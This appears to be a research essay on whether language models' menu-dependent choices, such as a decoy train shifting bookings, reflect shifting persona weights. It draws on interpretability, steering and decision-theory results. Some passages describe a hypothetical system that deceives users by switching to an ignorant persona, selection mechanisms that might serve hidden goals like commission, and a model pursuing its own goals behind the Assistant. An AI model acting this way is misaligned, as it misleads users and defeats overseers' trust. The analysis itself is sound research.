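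Related answers are evidence of several personas, but not of a change in their weights, because a mixture with fixed weights would also produce them. The model could also be matching its earlier words. To check this, the researcher could tell the model that a coin toss decided the booking. The booking would then be no evidence about the persona, so the greeting should no longer depend on it if the persona links the two answers.

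### Fixing the persona

Describing one persona in detail should shrink the decoy effect, as a long life story should. But the test is nearly useless with a strongly thrifty persona, which already books T almost every time. A better persona is someone who values an hour at 40 pounds, because they are indifferent between T and the flight and might book each half the time. If adding D still makes the model book T more often, a shift between personas is unlikely to be the reason.

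A persona that shortlists similar options, or judges differences relative to the range of values on the list, would still show a decoy effect. So would a model biased towards a certain position on the list, unless the test balances the order of the options. An effect caused by the model guessing the user's wishes might also remain, so the prompt has to state the user's tastes as well as the Assistant's.

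Descriptions can fix a persona very effectively. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that changing a model's internal state shifted its answers to a personality test, but the same changes had no observable effect once the prompt described an extroverted character. However, an answer that is already certain may not change even if the internal state does, which is another reason to test an undecided persona.

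| Possible cause | Unrelated answers when D is added | Decoy effect with an undecided persona fixed | Decoy effect with balanced order and neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona weights shift | Change by the predicted amount | Shrinks or disappears | Remains |
| Position | No change | Remains | Disappears or shrinks |
| Similar names compete | No change | Remains | Disappears |
| One chooser compares the options | No change | Remains | Remains |
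| Assistant revises its guess about the user | Change only if they depend on the user | Remains until the prompt states the user's tastes | Remains |

The unrelated answers also let us apply the total variation bound. If the share of emails with "Hi" rises by only three percentage points, the weights of the two personas moved by about five. If T's share rises by 30 points at the same time, at least 25 of them must come from something else, such as an irregular persona. With more than two personas, the test needs several questions, because weight could shift between personas that answer one question the same way without changing the answers to it.

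### What researchers have measured inside models

The other way to find out whether a persona has changed is to look inside the model. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers look for directions in these activations that correspond to traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find them. An automated system writes prompts that bring out a trait, such as flattery, and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector for that trait is the average difference in activations between the model's responses to the two sets of prompts.

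Anthropic tested this on two small open models. Prompts that encouraged a trait moved the activations along that trait's vector before the response began, and the size of the movement predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. Adding the vector artificially, which is called steering, produced the trait without any such prompt. Context can therefore change activations that affect a model's character. But these prompts were designed to change the character, so the results don't show that a list of trains would do the same.

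In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues recorded three models' activations in hundreds of roles and took the difference between the default Assistant's activations and the average across roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt other identities. Models also drifted away from the Assistant without any instruction to play a role. This happened in philosophical discussions about AI and in emotional conversations, but mostly not in coding and writing. Practical requests with a clear task kept the models close to the Assistant.

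Booking a train is a practical request, so this evidence counts against a large shift in persona. But the axis measures how closely a model keeps to its usual Assistant persona, so a thrifty Assistant and an extravagant one could be at the same point on it.

Gilg and colleagues trained a simple predictor to estimate from a model's activations how much it liked a task. In Gemma-3-27B, steering the activations for two tasks in opposite ways along the predictor's direction changed how often the model chose one of them from about 1% to 99%. The same direction still worked when the model played other characters. Harmless tasks scored higher along it than harmful ones for the default Assistant, while harmful tasks scored higher for an evil character. Beckmann and Butlin see this as a sign that the representations of preference themselves depend on the persona, which does more than filter how fixed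 judgements are expressed.

This lets researchers measure how much a model likes T before and after D appears. However, a higher reading for T would not show why the model likes it more. One persona could have compared T with D, or a persona that had always preferred T could have gained weight.

Larger behavioural experiments have the same limitation. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. No prompt assigned a persona. Changing the task affected preferences far more than rewording or changing the randomness setting did. For example, the rate at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in two regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Different implied authors could explain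 this, but so could one author choosing what suits each kind of text. Trhlik and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Finding an internal trace of the context is also not enough to show that it caused the choice. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) examined an AI agent that could go along with collusion. Some internal features differed between requests framed as losses and requests framed as gains, but most of the features that distinguished agents that went along from those that did not were not among them. The study concludes that the framing effect came from what built up over the conversation, not from a single direction at the moment of decision. If the same is true of lists of options, a persona vector could move when D appears without causing the booking.

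### Preferences outside the Assistant's voice

The preferences discussed so far have belonged to personas, but a result from Marks and colleagues complicates this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message saying that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks the model must do. The message stopped just before the result of the toss, and the model had to continue it rather than reply as the Assistant. In their example, heads meant a probability question about dice, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

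The same tendency appeared across 50 versions, which paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapped heads and tails. The pre-trained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave heads and tails a probability of around 50% each, so the tendency came from post-training.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, including the user. They don't think the result shows which is right. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference common to all personas, but they studied different models and asked them to choose tasks in character.

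A preference that all personas share would not produce a decoy effect by itself. It adds the same amount to an option's utility for every persona on every menu, so regularity still holds if the persona weights are fixed. But it could make a described persona choose more like the Assistant than its description suggests, so researchers have to measure how each persona chooses instead of relying on the description.

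Marks and colleagues also suggest that post-training might create a simple mechanism that selects whichever persona best serves a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, even if no persona has that goal. The persona weights could then depend on the menu for reasons unrelated to which texts usually contain it, so a shift that contradicts Bayes' rule could still be a change of persona.

### The missing experiment

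No published study appears to have measured persona representations while adding options to a menu. The closest is probably *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which recorded both movement along persona vectors and a model's decisions in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and steered the model along those vectors. It averaged the activations over the whole response, so the measurements include the effect of the decision's own wording. A menu experiment should measure activations just before the answer begins. At that point the same prompt gives essentially the same internal state every time, so the measurement can reflect only the persona weights, not which persona a particular run will produce.

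The experiment needs an open model that books T about half the time from {T, O} and almost never books D. The researchers would first find a direction in the model's internal state that separates the thrifty persona from the executive one, using texts unrelated to travel or prices. They would then vary the persona on the two-option list and measure how often the model books T at different positions along that direction. They could use this relationship to predict how many percentage points T's share should rise if adding D moves the internal state by a given amount.

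The lists should appear in every order, and some should use neutral names. Two further versions would test the Bayesian account in particular. If that account is right, labelling D's fare as a corporate rate should weaken or reverse the shift, and telling the model that a computer filled the list at random should remove it.

The decisive test is to hold the model's position along the direction at its value for the shorter list while the model reads the longer one. If a change of persona causes the decoy effect, this should remove it. Moving the position as far as the decoy moved it, while the model reads only T and O, should then produce the same rise in T's share. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they stopped models from moving too far from the Assistant, which cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on standard tests.

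Both interventions need controls, because a direction can affect the answer without having anything to do with the persona. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers removed the part of a steering direction that directly favored one of the answers. This largely eliminated the effect of steering at a late layer but not at a middle one. A menu experiment should include the same control and also test random directions of equal size.

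Even a positive result would leave one ambiguity. If the thrifty and executive personas differ only in how much they value an hour, a shift between them is the same as a single chooser starting to care more about price. The shift counts as a change of persona if other traits change too, such as how the assistant starts its emails. The direction should therefore come from texts that don't mention prices.

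## Whether such reversals are mistakes, and whose

Even if an experiment showed that listing train D changes the persona, the change might not be a mistake. Some sensible choices also break contraction consistency. The best-known example is the diner who switches to steak after seeing frogs' legs on the menu.

### What a menu can reveal

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell the original version, which Luce and Raiffa published in 1957. The customer orders fish, then switches to steak when the waiter says the restaurant also has frogs' legs and fried snails. The customer believes that only good restaurants can cook steak properly, and that only good restaurants serve frogs' legs and snails.

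Suppose the customer rates a good steak at 10, fish at 6 and a badly cooked steak at 0. Steak is the better order if the chance of a good kitchen is above 60%. If the customer puts that chance at 50% after reading the short menu and 90% after reading the long one, they should order fish from the first and steak from the second. Their tastes are the same both times. Kalai and colleagues describe a version of this customer as having two rankings, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without, so from the orders alone the customer looks the same as a system with two personas.

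In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a guest takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple because taking the last apple would be rude, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. In another, a woman agrees to have coffee with a man she has just met, but goes home when he adds that they could also smoke marijuana, because she has learned something about him from the offer.

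Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the menu plays different roles in these examples. The offer of marijuana gives the woman information she could have learned in some other way. Whether the guest can politely take an apple depends on what else is on the tray, even though the guest learns nothing new about apples from it.

A compromise can depend on the menu in the same way. Luce and Raiffa imagined an arbitrator who considers how far each party to a bargain falls short of its best possible result. If one party's best results become impossible, its shortfall shrinks, and the arbitrator moves the settlement in the other party's favour even though the old settlement is still available. An assistant that tried to be fair to two kinds of traveller could break contraction consistency for this reason.

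We can make all these choices consistent by describing the options more fully, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" count as different options. But if every change of menu created new options, no choice could violate the condition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore treat options as different only when they differ in a feature that matters to the chooser. Deciding which features matter requires knowing the chooser's aims, so Sen's argument still applies.

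### Evidence about the food and evidence about the diner

The customer averages the value of steak over good and bad kitchens, much as an averaging assistant averages its personas' utilities, and in both cases the menu changes the weights. But the customer's weights reflect how good the food is likely to be, while the assistant's reflect which persona is choosing. Adding D reveals nothing about T, whose fare and journey time were already listed.

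If the waiter had said at the start that the kitchen was excellent, the frogs' legs would have made no difference. But no extra fact about T would stop D from affecting the assistant this way, because each persona already knows everything about T that it cares about.

The analogy works better if the user wrote the list. Someone who types in a slow train for 75 pounds probably cares about money, so D is evidence about which booking would suit that person. If a website listed every departure that morning, D is not evidence about the user, and there is no good reason to book T more often. The two lists could look identical to the model. Whether the reversal is reasonable therefore depends on where the list came from, which an observer can't learn from the bookings.

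### The persona, the predictor and the booking system

The personas are not to blame, since each was assumed to have stable preferences.

Considered purely as a predictor of text, the language model is right to raise the thrifty persona's weight from 0.4 to 0.7 if lists with D really are that much more common in that persona's texts. A model that left the weight at 0.4 would predict worse. Contraction consistency does not apply to these predictions, because it is a condition on choices and the predictor only estimates what different people would choose. Similarly, someone who expects a student to take the train and a banker to fly has not changed their mind about trains. The predictor would be mistaken, however, if it raised the weight after reading that a computer had filled the list at random.

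The deployed system is different because it spends a user's money. Suppose the user has the executive's tastes, so the train is 180 pounds worse than the flight once the hours are counted. Without D, the assistant books the train 40% of the time, and the user loses an average of 72 pounds. With D, it books the train 70% of the time, and the average loss rises to 126 pounds. Adding D, a train that nobody would take, therefore costs this user 54 pounds on average. A user with thrifty tastes gains 18 pounds on average, because the assistant books the flight less often.

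Even if the weights describe the users accurately, the system still has to decide how to use those weights. Suppose 70% of the people who list D are thrifty. An assistant that draws a persona at random according to the weights gives 58% of them their favourite (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always books T gives 70% of them their favourite. If 60% of the people who leave D out are executives, always booking the flight, O, also satisfies more of that group than drawing a persona does. So the assistant that satisfies the most users switches from O to T whenever D appears, which violates contraction consistency.

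However, executives lose three times as much from a wrong booking. For the users who list D, the average loss is 54 pounds if the assistant always books the train, 42 pounds if it always books the flight, and about 50 pounds if it draws a persona. To minimize the average loss, the assistant should book the flight from both lists. An assistant can therefore predict correctly what a user would choose and still choose badly for a user whose tastes are uncertain.

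### Paying to go round in a circle

The money pump is the traditional argument that inconsistency is a real fault. Someone who can be led round a circle of swaps, paying a little each time, ends up with what they started with and less money.

Suppose the user has a ticket for T. A website offers to exchange it for O for a fee of 5 pounds, and later offers to change it back for another 5. The executive persona accepts the first offer and the thrifty persona accepts the second, because each values its preferred ticket at far more than 5 pounds above the other. If the assistant draws a new persona for each offer, and the weights stay at 0.6 for the executive and 0.4 for the thrifty persona, the probability that it accepts both offers and returns the user to T is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the website shows D alongside the second offer, the thrifty persona's weight rises to 0.7 for that choice, and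 the probability rises to 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42.

| How the assistant decides | Full circle if D is never shown | Full circle if D is shown with the second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a new persona for each offer | 24% | 42% |
| Gives its most probable answer each time, with no record of the first swap | 0% | 100% |
| Keeps one persona throughout | 0% | 0% |

With fixed weights, the probability for an assistant that redraws is w(1 − w), which is at most 25%. But such an assistant loses money even without D, so satisfying regularity does not protect it. If the website kept offering whichever ticket the user didn't have, it would collect an average of about 240 pounds per 100 offers without D. Showing D each time the user held the flight ticket would raise this to about 323 pounds. An assistant that always gives its most probable answer would lose money this way only if its weights shifted.

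The risk from the money pump also depends on whether the assistant has a record of earlier requests, and is greatest when it has none. If both offers come in one conversation, the text includes the first swap. Only the executive persona would have paid for that swap, so by Bayes' rule it now has all the weight, and showing D can't change this. If each persona made the wrong choice 10% of the time, the chance of the assistant making both swaps would be 9% without D and 15% with it.

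The same two personas could also avoid the pump by acting as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. John Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?* that such a committee never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has. A committee of the thrifty and executive personas would likewise keep whichever of T and O it started with. It would look indecisive but would lose nothing to the website.

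A drawback of vetoes is that the committee would also refuse two exchanges that together benefit both members if each exchange alone harms one of them. Wentworth's argument covers only choices with known outcomes, and he leaves extending it to uncertainty as an open problem.

### Where the preferences belong

Calling a reversal inconsistent suggests there is one agent whose preferences it contradicts. Marks and colleagues describe several views of where that agent might be, if there is one.

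On what they call the operating system view, the language model is a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. They credit earlier work, including that of Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, with the idea that models simulate characters. On this view, no agent reversed a preference when D changed the booking, because a different character answered. The fault lies with the people who built a system in which an extra line on a list can decide which character spends the user's money.

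At the other extreme is the view that the model has its own goals, perhaps very unlike a human's, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Marks and colleagues call this the shoggoth view, after an imaginary monster wearing a mask. On this view, the same decoy effect in the model's bookings could come from a real inconsistency in its preferences or from a faithful performance of two characters by a model that has no preference about trains.

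Evidence from outside conversations counts against both the view that a model has strong goals of its own and the view that it only predicts text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it treated them as part of a programming notebook and continued the file. A model with such goals would presumably show them there too. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did two things that a pure predictor of text would not. It always changed the subject when given the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, and it tended to continue a coin toss in the Assistant's favour even when it wasn't writing as the Assistant.

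An intermediate view puts the goal in the mechanism that selects personas. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know, so the system would deceive its users without any persona lying.

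A decoy effect caused by shifting weights has the same structure, since the system reverses its choice although no persona does. The personas' consistency does not help a user with the wrong ticket, just as Bob's honesty does not help a user who wanted to know about the Olympics. But the switch to Bob serves the goal of hiding something, while a shift that follows Bayes' rule need not serve any goal. If added options kept moving bookings towards whatever paid the developer the most commission, that would be a reason to suspect that the selection mechanism serves a goal.

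Marks and colleagues do not choose between these views. They expect much more post-training to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. But post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not find their persona account any less useful that year.

### One ranking or several

The 2025 paper *Utility Engineering* argues that large models already have value systems in a meaningful sense. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a preference cycle was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

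This is good evidence that the models did not draw on a wide range of opposed personas for these questions. If two personas had exactly opposite rankings and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model drew a new persona for each answer, 21% of triples would form a cycle. But personas with different tastes in travel could still agree about most of the 500 outcomes. The models also chose between only two outcomes at a time, so the experiment could not show whether adding a third would have changed the persona weights.

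A coherent ranking also doesn't show whether the preferences belong to the model or to the Assistant character, since either could produce the same answers if its preferences were stable. Gilg and colleagues found that a description of another character can replace the Assistant's preferences, which fits better with the preferences belonging to the character.

Several later papers question how much these rankings explain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* replicates the coherent rankings but reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and the preferences inferred from these choices described the models' actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. The mismatches Ford and colleagues found are a less direct objection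 because they concern models' judgments of a user's tastes.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this condition more often than such noise can explain. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained significant when the wording and order of the options were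 held fixed.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings with fixed weights, which often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. They measured the effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
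| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The fit for OLMo's jokes was unreliable. In tests on artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five.

The city results make it harder to treat every ranking as a set of values. The question of which of two cities is larger has a correct answer, so OLMo's several rankings probably reflect gaps in its knowledge or different rules of thumb. Similar errors could produce extra rankings in the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues call their picture a "parliament of thoughts", but say it describes behaviour, not a mechanism. Because they keep the weights on the rankings fixed, their results support several rankings in some models but do not show that context changes the weights.

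These results don't necessarily conflict with the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*. The models differ, and Gemma 4 31B shows that how many rankings a single model has can depend on the subject. A coherent overall ranking can also hide disagreement that matters to users because, as Chawla and colleagues point out, each user receives only one sampled answer. If the thrifty persona has 30% of the weight, the assistant's most frequent choice is always the flight, but three users in ten get the train.
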